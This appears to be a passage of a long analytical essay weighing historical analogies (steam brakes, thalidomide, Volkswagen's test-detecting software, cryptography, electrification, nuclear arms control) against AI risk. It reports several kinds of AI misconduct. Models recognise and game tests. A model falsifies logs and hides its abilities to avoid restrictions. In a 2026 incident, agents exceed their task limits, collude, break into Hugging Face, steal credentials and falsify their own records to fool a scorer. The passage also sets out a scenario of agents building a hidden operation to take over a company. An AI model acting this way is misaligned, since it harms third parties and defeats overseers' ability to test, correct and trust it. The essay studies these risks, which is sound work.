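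The war comparison may also understate the danger. France and Germany both had human generals and similar weapons, so each had a reasonable chance against the other. If a superintelligence were far more capable than its opponents, its makers would have much worse odds than France did. On the other hand, an AI that wanted to take over would also get roughly one attempt. If it failed, people would be warned and might shut down similar systems, though one commenter doubted that they would stay cautious for long. Either way, the AI would have a reason to wait until it was likely to succeed, which would leave people with fewer early failures to learn from.

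### Olah's scale of difficulty

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has drawn a graph on which people can show how hard they think the problem is. Its scale runs from trivial to impossible, passing through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, in that order. P versus NP is the mathematical question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and it has been open for more than fifty years. People can spread their confidence along the scale instead of choosing one point. On Yudkowsky's view, most of the confidence would go towards the impossible end.

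Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has said that if developers only need to train away easily detected faults, the problem is at the trivial or steam-engine end of the scale. He would expect them to succeed in that case, but thinks they could still fail.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes this. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes. According to a story that may not be true, he crashed it into a wall. Pumps don't need brakes, so no one had learned to fit them in seventy years of working with pumps. In the essay's thought experiment, someone builds that vehicle knowing that any serious mistake will be fatal. Brakes are easy to add once the builder knows they are missing. A developer of superintelligence might likewise fail because of one easily corrected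 mistake, with no chance to correct it.

In the table of faults, the missing brakes would count as a single fault, but builders had almost no chance of finding it by working on earlier machines. The essay adds that even if developers knew how to align a superintelligence, they might skip the work to stay ahead of a rival. It gives a rough guess of about 10% for the risk of extinction from misalignment if alignment is easy and the methods that work on weaker systems also work on superintelligence.

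One commenter objected that Olah's scale should already include the difficulty of succeeding on the first attempt, so a problem that must be solved on the first attempt would not count as a steam engine. Another took the scale to measure total effort, however it is spent. A third pointed out that developers train many smaller models before a large one, and that the possibility of a new fault at each step does not make a fatal one likely. This last objection is the most serious, because the essay's title says that people will "likely" die. The example of the brakes shows that a simple fault can stay hidden until the first real trial, but not how often that happens.

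The landmarks on the scale are awkward guides to superintelligence because people reached them, or are still trying to, with the help of repeated failures. Britain got safe boilers only after explosions had killed well over a thousand people. A fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft before it carried anyone into orbit. Mathematicians have published many wrong answers to P versus NP and suffered nothing worse than embarrassment. Someone who puts alignment near the steam engine therefore also has to say how many failures she expects developers to need, and how many of them will come while the systems are still too weak to do irreversible harm.

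## Trained systems, and systems that act against their operators

People who reject comparisons between AI and older machines usually give one of two reasons. Some say that developers train an AI instead of designing it, so they don't understand it the way a boilermaker understands a boiler. Others say that an AI, unlike a boiler, might act against the people who run it. Either difference could be relevant when comparing AI with boilers or airliners.

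### Google Maps and a bridge drawing

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at METR, contrasted training with design in a conversation with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. Wiblin suggested that people who don't worry about AI think of it as a tool, and Cotra offered Google Maps as an example. She thinks the comparison fails because someone decided what Google Maps should look like and wrote code to match. Nobody produces modern AI systems that way.

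A programmer who wants to know why Google Maps avoids toll roads for a certain user can look for the code that does it. An engineer can learn even more from the drawing of a bridge. The drawing gives the length, thickness and material of each beam, so she can calculate how much load the beam will carry and what would happen if it rusted through. She can do this before anyone builds the bridge, and a colleague can check her calculations.

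A neural network has a complete description too. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that people fully understand its lowest level, where the weights are just numbers and the neurons are simple functions. A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. It outputs the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. With inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.8 and −0.5, the output is:

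2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1

Anyone can check the arithmetic a neural network does with a weight of 0.8, but nobody can tell from that number whether the weight helps the network to spell, to flatter its users or to recognise a trick question, because that depends on billions of other weights. An engineer knows what a beam is for because someone put it there for a purpose, whereas training produces no record of what a weight is for.

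Google Maps is no longer a pure example of a designed system, since for several years it has used a neural network to help predict arrival times. Drivers still trust the predictions because they can compare them with the time they arrive.

### Drugs and learned driving software

Doctors have long relied on drugs that nobody understood. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but scientists did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still argue about how they work. Doctors could use these drugs because they had seen the effects on many patients. Modern regulators likewise ask for trials that show what a drug does, even if nobody can fully explain how it works.

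Evidence from trials covers only the conditions that were tested. In the late 1950s doctors began to give thalidomide, a sedative, to pregnant women, although its makers had no good evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. In this report's terms, the doctors were using the drug outside its operating domain. About 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations.

Driverless cars also contain trained networks, which detect pedestrians and other vehicles. Nobody can identify which weights represent a pedestrian, yet Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. A trained system can be dependable, but engineers have to rely on trials to show it, whereas a bridge builder could use calculations. Cotra's contrast therefore defeats a comparison with bridges but is a much weaker objection to a comparison with drugs, which are also tested in trials.

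Drug trials work because a pill has the same chemistry in the trial as it does at home. Researchers do hide from patients whether they have received the drug or a placebo, since patients who expect to feel better often do. Testers of a capable AI might have to hide the test from the AI itself, because it could behave differently if it detected the test.

### When a system can recognise a test

A crack in an aircraft's wing may be hard to find, but inspecting the wing doesn't make it harder to find. A capable AI, however, might behave better under inspection if it had what Cotra calls *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. It might know that it is a machine learning model, which company is training it, and what its trainers like and dislike. She stresses that this is a kind of knowledge, like knowledge of physics, and doesn't imply consciousness.

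Cotra expects developers to give their models this knowledge because it makes them more useful. For example, an assistant that knows when its training data ends can warn users that it lacks information about recent events. Wiblin told her that a sceptical blogger could imagine a system that did science and engineering without any concept of itself. Cotra agreed that someone could build one, but thought it would take deliberate effort to keep the knowledge out.

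Wiblin described the resulting problem with two rules that a model might follow. One is to always do the right thing, and the other is to do the right thing only when someone is testing it. A model following either rule would pass every test. He then raised the objection that training would have no reason to produce the second rule, since it is more complicated and seems to bring no extra reward.

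Cotra replied that dishonesty might well earn a model extra reward. Suppose developers reward a model for writing good code with a limited budget for experiments. If the model secretly charges some of its experiments to another team, it can run more of them and write better code. Developers who don't notice will reward it for cheating. Training would then favour a model that is dishonest only when it would not get caught. This is a good answer wherever the developers' checks are imperfect, but it doesn't show how often training has that result.

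A system doesn't have to recognise every test to make testing less informative. Suppose it misbehaves with probability *r* when it does not suspect a test, and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share *d* of the tests, testers will see it misbehave at the lower rate of (1 − *d*)*r*. By the failure-free formula, *n* clean tests show with 95% confidence that this lower rate is below about 3/*n*. For real use, where the system suspects nothing, they show only that:

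*r* < 3 / (*n*(1 − *d*))

The table gives the result for 300 clean tests.

| Share of tests the system recognises | Rate of misbehaviour still possible in real use |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 20% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

If a system recognised 90% of tests, a tester could compensate by running ten times as many, but no number would be enough if the system recognised them all. The calculation assumes that recognition is random, which favours the tester, because a system might recognise every test of a certain type and make those tests useless. However, a system that often mistook real use for a test would behave better than the table suggests.

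### Volkswagen's emissions software

A machine does not need intelligence to behave differently during a test. In about 2006, engineers at Volkswagen began to design a diesel engine for the American market. According to the Justice Department, one of them later admitted that they wrote software to recognise an official test when they realised they could not meet the stricter American emissions limits. The department's account of the company's guilty plea says the engineers could not design an engine that would both meet those limits and attract enough customers.

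Volkswagen's software detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. According to the regulators' notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, it used signs including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The steering wheel's position helped because nobody steers during a test, when the car's wheels turn on rollers. When the software detected a test, it turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

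The cars would have passed the laboratory test however many times it was repeated. The deception was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University attached measuring equipment to cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

Some machines therefore behave differently when someone is watching. The Volkswagen case is still an imperfect precedent for AI, because people wrote the software in order to cheat. An honest engineer who read the code could have found the cheating, and honest managers could have prevented it. The law could also punish those responsible, and Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. The worry about AI is that training could produce the same behavior in a model even if its developers were all honest and didn't know it was there.

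The case is strong evidence that tests can fail in this way, but it doesn't show how likely training is to cause such failures. It also suggests a remedy: measuring what the system does in real use. That worked for cars because an instrument in the exhaust pipe measures emissions accurately whatever the software is doing. No comparable instrument exists for measuring an AI system's honesty, and measurement in real use would come too late if the first serious failure could not be undone.

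### Signs of test recognition in AI models

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can search that reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research tests models for deception. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025) reports that its researchers first saw unprompted remarks of this sort in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases.

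In a study published in September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI examined a stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 model that rewarded success at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. They gave versions of the model from early and late in this stage the same tests for misconduct, such as lying or hiding abilities. The share of cases in which the model remarked that it was being tested for misconduct rose from 2% to 20.6%. In a follow-up from March 2026, OpenAI points out that the training had not included tests of this kind. Unlike with Volkswagen's software, nobody had set out to teach the model to recognise them.

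The remarks also affected what the model did. Hobbhahn explains that the model behaved covertly more often when the researchers deleted such remarks from its reasoning and let it continue, and less often when they inserted them into other reasoning. He doesn't know why the effect was only partial. One possibility is that deleting the words doesn't remove all of the recognition.

If the remarks recorded every case of recognition, a share of about 20% would do little harm, as the table above shows. Hobbhahn is concerned about the other 80%, where the model may have recognised the test without writing that it had. He says Apollo now spends much longer building each test, because its researchers have to make it convincing. This sometimes means adapting the test to a model's false beliefs. In one test, they wanted OpenAI's o4-mini to read about its successor, but the model would not accept that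 a model called o4 existed, so they had to change the whole story.

Training rewards a model for guessing what the grader wants, which is a simpler explanation for this behaviour than a plan to deceive anyone. In an example from OpenAI, researchers asked a model for a random odd number but left stray text in view that described a grader rewarding even numbers. The model answered 4. Guessing what the grader wants does not always lead to good behaviour. The model in the March follow-up reasoned more and more about graders and oversight, but its overall rate of misconduct in one test ended close to where it had started.

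The same follow-up contains one of the clearest recent examples of correction. In a test called Log Falsification, the model has a strong incentive to falsify records of readings over a limit. It did so 95.2% of the time at the end of the task-focused stage, but only 0.7% of the time by OpenAI's release of o3, after safety training. Remarks about graders and oversight also fell, from 54.9% of cases to 2.7%.

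That is a very large improvement, and people who expect developers to fix faults as they find them can fairly cite it. But the researchers say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest or learned to stop writing about the grader. Over the same period, misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in a test of whether a model would hide its abilities to avoid restrictions. In real use, OpenAI found remarks about graders or oversight in only about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, so this looks so far mostly like a problem for the people who run tests.

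### Computer security as a source

If an AI might look for gaps in the measures meant to control it, computer security seems a better source of comparisons than bridges or aircraft. A bridge builder needs one design that bears the expected loads, and those loads are not chosen to exploit its weak points. The designer of a cipher, however, has to guard against every attack that a clever opponent can think of, including ones that have not occurred to her.

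For this reason cryptographers put little trust in their own opinion of their work. Anyone can devise a cipher that he cannot break himself, so cryptographers publish their designs and let other experts attack them for years. They have also learned that a complicated design may be weaker than a simple one. In the 1920s the makers of the German Enigma machine added a part that sent each letter back through the wheels a second time. This scrambled the message more thoroughly, but it also meant that the machine could never encode a letter as itself, which codebreakers exploited in the Second World War. A developer who keeps adding safeguards to an AI may likewise introduce new weaknesses.

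In most computer security, the opponent is outside the product. AI developers build the system they are guarding against, which gives them some advantages. They can try to train it not to want to get around them, and if they succeed, they no longer have an opponent. They can also read its written reasoning and run thousands of copies in staged situations. However, they want the system to do useful work, so they have to give it access and tools, which makes the risk more like embezzlement by a clerk than burglary.

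After a break-in, a company can also repair the damage by closing the gap, changing its passwords and restoring its files from a copy. Most large organisations suffer break-ins sooner or later and carry on, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence might not be survivable. Computer security is therefore a poor guide to how much failure people could survive with AI, though it is still a good guide to how to test it.

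The comparison also does not show whether an AI is hostile. Designers can sensibly assume an intelligent opponent, but they would do so whether or not one existed. Some optimists have argued that the hostile behaviour pessimists predicted has not appeared as models have become more capable, and that this counts against the whole comparison. That argument became harder to make in the summer of 2026.

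### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit faults in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the records. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

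Much of the trouble began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work. They then concluded that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained improperly. Most of what they did next, including the break-in, was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

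Cotra and her fellow investigators found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They estimated that this was the main motive of around 60% of the agents, while roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or for other agents' records. Cotra had assumed that the agents attacked to steal the answers. Words like "wanted" here describe the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that caused their behaviour.

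The agents' instructions told them to use only the intended fault, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One agent noted this but decided to carry on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few held back. One agent refused to take part in the attack, and another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen access. A third stopped a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did so.

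This was a goal failure. The agents were very capable, and a more capable agent with the same aim might have done more damage. The failure also counts against Loosemore's argument that a highly intelligent machine could not ignore instructions it understood, because these agents understood the limits of their task well enough to state them, and most of them still exceeded those limits.

Computer security is a useful source of comparisons here because the agents behaved much more like intruders than like faulty boilers. Earlier that summer OpenAI had discovered that agents had gained access they should not have had. It paused some tests, closed the gap and restarted on 7 July. By the following evening agents were again communicating without permission, whereas a boiler fault does not adapt to a repair. Still, Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July, so the defenders could respond in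 this case as they do to human intruders.

### Pursuing a task and seeking power

This episode shows that present-day agents will sometimes do things they know to be forbidden, on a large scale and over several days, to pass a test, but it does not show that they had a lasting aim to take power. Their efforts were mostly directed at the scorer. In about 7% of the activity records examined, agents had falsified parts of their own record, but the reasoning the investigators saw was about deceiving an automated check. Trying to hide from people is the first thing one would expect from a system with long-term plans of its own, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of it.

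However, the agents often helped one another when it did nothing for their own tasks, and several took risks that ended their own runs early so that others could learn something. Some also wrote that they wanted to increase the group's general abilities, which is closer to seeking power than a single agent's cheating would be. One researcher suggested a more ordinary explanation, that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose.

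Second, the agents gathered access and stolen credentials while pursuing a quite narrow goal. This supports the argument that an AI can have reasons to seek power whatever its final aim. It does not show that the agents would have kept the access for its own sake after passing the test.

Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, is more pessimistic, though she speaks for herself and not her employer. She feels that the incident went more than half the way from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks agents might next set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and gradually gain control of the company's work. The most advanced agents, she thinks, will probably be capable of setting up such an operation within about six months, by early 2027. She grants that the July agents were not trying very hard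 to be stealthy or to pursue a long-term plan, but thinks they easily could have done so if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer.

Cotra's argument is mostly about what agents can do, and the incident supports that well. It is weaker evidence about what they will try to do. A man who picks the lock of his office at night to fetch his own coat has shown that he can pick locks and that he will break a rule when it suits him. His employer has good reason to change the locks, but she doesn't yet have evidence that he means to rob the safe. A reader of Cotra's essay similarly suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating and hiding information had become useful ways to do it, though the damage to Hugging Face was the same whatever their motive.

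The investigation also has limits that could bias its findings in either direction. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied for much of the reading on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two AI models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out, and they found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They also did not study what happened after 13 July, when agents gained access to more of OpenAI's own systems.

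Evidence of a lasting aim would instead show the same aim recurring in agents with unrelated tasks, or agents keeping their access after their tasks had ended and no scorer could reward them for it. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out the questions closest to this: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

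## Whether AI will be adopted and contained like earlier technologies

People decide whether to buy an AI system, what to connect it to and when to switch it off, whatever aims the system has. Some comparisons with older technologies are about these people and their institutions, and only indirectly about the system itself.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the best-known comparison of this kind in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will change the economy over decades. The historical part of their argument runs roughly as follows:

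Premise 1: New AI abilities bring few benefits or dangers until companies turn them into products and people use those products.

Premise 2: Earlier technologies with uses in many industries took decades to spread, and AI is spreading slowest where mistakes are costly.

Premise 3: Companies that neglect safety tend to lose ground to companies that don't.

Conclusion: Society will have time to notice problems with AI and adapt to them.

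### Factories, hospitals and driverless cars

Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor take this example from the economic historian Paul David. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. They also had to hire, train and manage their workers differently.

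The delay occurred because factories had to reorganise work, and firms adopting AI have to do the same. An insurer that gives its staff a chatbot but still sends every claim past the same three managers is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the belts.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as which defendants might reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old methods. One of their examples is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which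 doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. The example is a reason for hospitals to be slow to trust complicated models, but it also shows that they aren't always slow enough, because they were already using this one when researchers exposed its faults.

For Premise 3, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four driverless-car companies. Waymo was the most cautious and leads the industry. Uber sold its self-driving unit, Cruise fell behind after California suspended its permits, and Tesla faces lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety caused much of the other three companies' trouble. That is plausible for Cruise, but four companies are a small sample, and Ford closed Argo AI even though it had no crash like Uber's in Tempe.

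They also describe an industry in which the pattern did not hold. Social media companies competed with TikTok by relying more heavily on algorithms to choose what people see, and neither the market nor regulators did much to restrain them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the difference is in how easily harm can be traced, since people can easily trace a crash to a faulty car, whereas researchers still dispute what social media does to its users. Premise 3 therefore applies much less to an assistant whose mistakes its customers never discover than to AI products whose failures are easy to see and trace.

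### How Narayanan and Kapoor have qualified their view

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor corrected readers who took "normal" to mean dull or predictable. They restated their thesis that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so people have many chances to intervene. They consider this claim almost a tautology.

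Kapoor and Narayanan also separated their argument about the economy, which depends on slow adoption, from their argument about safety. The safety argument depends on the view that people can control AI through measures such as monitoring it and limiting what it can reach, even if nobody has managed to give it the right aims. A reader can accept one argument and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson takes roughly this mixed view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan described him in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, as agreeing that AI will change jobs slowly but believing that its dangers justify extraordinary government action. They replied that governments would do better to strengthen society's defences. But they agreed that slow adoption doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, because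 an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works.

Narayanan and Kapoor had made a larger concession in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. They wrote it with their main opponents, who had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become superintelligent. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if anyone developed and deployed such a system within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think building strong AGI would require slow learning from the real world. In a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on*,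 Narayanan called the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

Under that condition, the history of electricity is a guide only to what happens before superintelligence, so it cannot show that superintelligence will be manageable. People who expect a discontinuity within five years could accept nearly all of the comparison.

### Objections to the comparison with electricity

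*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that AI may spread slowly but denies that this makes it ordinary. It argues, correctly, that how fast institutions adopt a technology is evidence about the institutions, not the technology. Americans took up cigarettes over about half a century, and smoking was a national habit before doctors had firm evidence that it caused lung cancer. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they only meant to recommend treating AI like other powerful technologies, not to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. But they also say that AI will remain a tool under human control. That depends on the machine as well as its users, and the slow spread of electric motors is no evidence for it.

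Another objection is that software can spread without new factories. A factory owner who wanted electric motors had to buy them, wire the building and perhaps move to a new one, while an office worker needs only a web browser. The critic thinks search engines, smartphones and social media, which spread within years, are better comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a product is not the same as use. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. They do grant that people now have to decide about a new AI product as soon as they hear of it, whereas in the 1990s they got used to the internet gradually while they waited for computers to become cheap enough to buy.

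The most serious objection is that an AI could become dangerous inside the company that develops it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so slow adoption by customers did nothing to prevent the attack.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will enter a loop in which each system helps to build a better one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers now produce, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic adds that AI can't yet design its own successor and that such a loop isn't inevitable. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and the company has an interest in appearing ahead. Still, this acceleration is happening before the public uses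 the resulting models.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a loop would produce superintelligence, because an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But in the Asterisk statement, they agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. That view is hard to reconcile with their claim that risks arise when people deploy AI and not when developers build it.

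### The claim that AI is different

Many of these objections depend on the claim that AI differs from every earlier technology. The critic of Narayanan and Kapoor says that earlier technologies helped people to think, while AI imitates thinking. Sceptics reply that proponents of this claim can use it to dismiss any evidence. If someone mentions that electricity spread slowly, proponents can say that electricity was not intelligent, and if someone mentions that today's models usually behave well, they can say that these models are too weak to count. They can dismiss any practical obstacle, such as the time an experiment takes, by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round it.

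The complaint is fair against anyone who gives all of these answers, because no past technology, present system or practical difficulty could then count as evidence against the prediction. There is also reason to distrust long chains of deduction about a machine nobody has seen. Economists still disagree about how much the internet added to economic growth, even though they have records of what happened.

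A difference between AI and other technologies can be specific enough to examine. It takes about twenty years to raise and educate an accountant, whereas a company can copy a trained model very quickly. This removes one reason to expect skilled AI workers to be scarce, but not the reason to expect drug regulators to review drugs slowly. Someone who says that AI is different should therefore name a relevant difference for each expectation based on earlier technologies that they reject.

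Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people working with AI will keep doing most tasks at least as well as AI alone, which would help people stay in charge. A critic points out that Garry Kasparov, who lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, believed something similar about chess. For some years a person playing with a computer could beat the strongest computers, but by about 2013 the person no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess a special case because computers win by calculating very fast. The critic replies that predicting the shapes of proteins does not depend on speed, and that AI far outperformed people at that too. The two sides are now arguing about whether speed explains AI's advantage and looking for cases where speed does not matter, which is much more useful than arguing about whether AI is different.

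People who believe in continuity can also protect their view from evidence. The critic observes that someone who rejects every predicted break with the past because earlier predictions were wrong will never accept that a technology could bring a bigger change than the last one did. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this when they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their framework. However, they say that strong AGI within a decade would prove them wrong. Likewise, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have failed if no loop of self-improvement has begun by about 2035.

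Narayanan and Kapoor use past technologies to predict how quickly AI will spread, but in the policy part of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they say that no useful reference class exists for the risks of AI. Both positions may be correct, because companies and hospitals have a long record of adopting new machines, while AI that could cause a catastrophe has no record. If so, the history of electricity is not evidence that AI won't cause a catastrophe.

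### How fast AI is spreading in 2026

In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years:

(50 − 22) / 0.5 = 56 months

Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and more than half by the early 1920s. AI seems to be spreading faster than electricity did, but slowly enough that firms have some time to react.

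However, the two figures measure different things. The survey counts a firm as a user even if its staff use AI only occasionally, while the figure for motors is the share of power that was electric. The share of work people do with AI would be a closer comparison, and by that measure AI adoption would look much slower. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

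Individuals have adopted AI much faster than firms. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users in 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor played down its early growth, noting that it gained its first 100 million users in about two months but apparently reached only 200 million a year later. They suggested that it had run out of curious early users. The number has since grown sixfold, so the slowdown did not last. Their other criticism, that the total does not show how long people use ChatGPT or what they use it for, still applies.

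The figure that matters depends on the danger. Adoption by firms matters more for jobs, because jobs change when employers reorganise. For fraud or cyberattacks, the number of people with access matters more, because criminals can use a new tool without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Neither figure would help predict an accident during testing at an AI company.

### Nuclear weapons and shared danger

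Narayanan and Kapoor accept a comparison between AI and nuclear power but reject the more common one with nuclear weapons. They leave military AI aside. They say governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, because a country that skimped on safety at its power stations would mainly harm itself. They expect accidents with civilian AI to mainly harm the country responsible too. This is only roughly true even of nuclear power, since fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe. It may be less true of AI, since OpenAI's agents harmed a company other than the one testing them.

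People who fear that AI could endanger everyone usually prefer the comparison with weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued that governments could cooperate to stop AI from taking over because none of them wants that to happen. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid nuclear war even at the height of the Cold War, because neither wanted to be destroyed. He expects little cooperation on cyberattacks, which governments carry out against each other.

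In Hinton's example, the two governments cooperated because both recognised the danger. They had seen what happened to Hiroshima and had tested much larger bombs themselves. Even so, they did not set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war. Governments have seen no comparable demonstration of an AI takeover, and many experts doubt that a takeover is possible. Hinton's comparison is good reason to think that rivals can cooperate against a danger they both believe in, but it doesn't show that they will come to believe in the danger of an AI takeover soon enough.

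In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a different argument from the comparison with nuclear weapons, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to building a superintelligence would threaten every other state, because it might use the system to dominate them or might lose control of it. Its rivals would therefore try to sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. They think the prospect of sabotage could deter states from racing ahead. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

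Mutual assured destruction deterred states from using weapons they already had, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to deter states from finishing an AI system. Their proposal is closer to Israel's 1981 bombing of a reactor that Iraq was building. Some historians think that attack led Iraq to start a larger and more secret nuclear programme.

### Uranium, chips and copied files

A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and separating it takes large, specialised plants. Inspectors can visit these plants and measure the material. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

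Kapoor and Narayanan say that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspection and sometimes military force, and was possible only because enriched uranium is so hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck and that rival states can match the leading systems within months.

Recent evidence supports them on finished models. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind closed ones. By comparison, the Soviet Union, with the help of spies, tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. If a government persuaded the leading AI companies to keep a dangerous model private, it might delay the spread of similar abilities by only about four months. Software companies could use that time to repair some of their products. The estimate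 is for general ability, so the gap could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill. It would also grow if developers stopped publishing their best open models.

Model weights also differ from uranium in that they can be copied. A developer who publishes a model's weights still has them, unlike a country that gives away a bomb. Once thousands of people have downloaded the file, no inspector can collect every copy.

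Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore too quick to say that AI has no physical bottleneck. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to track these chips, much as they track material for nuclear bombs. But the chips are more like an enrichment plant than like uranium, because their owner can use them again for the next model. Controls on chips could make it harder to train new models and could limit how many copies a group can run at once, but they would not prevent anyone from copying an existing model.

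The four-month gap also casts some doubt on how well such controls work. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, although the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Nobody knows how wide the gap would be without these restrictions.

### Hidden training and systems that act

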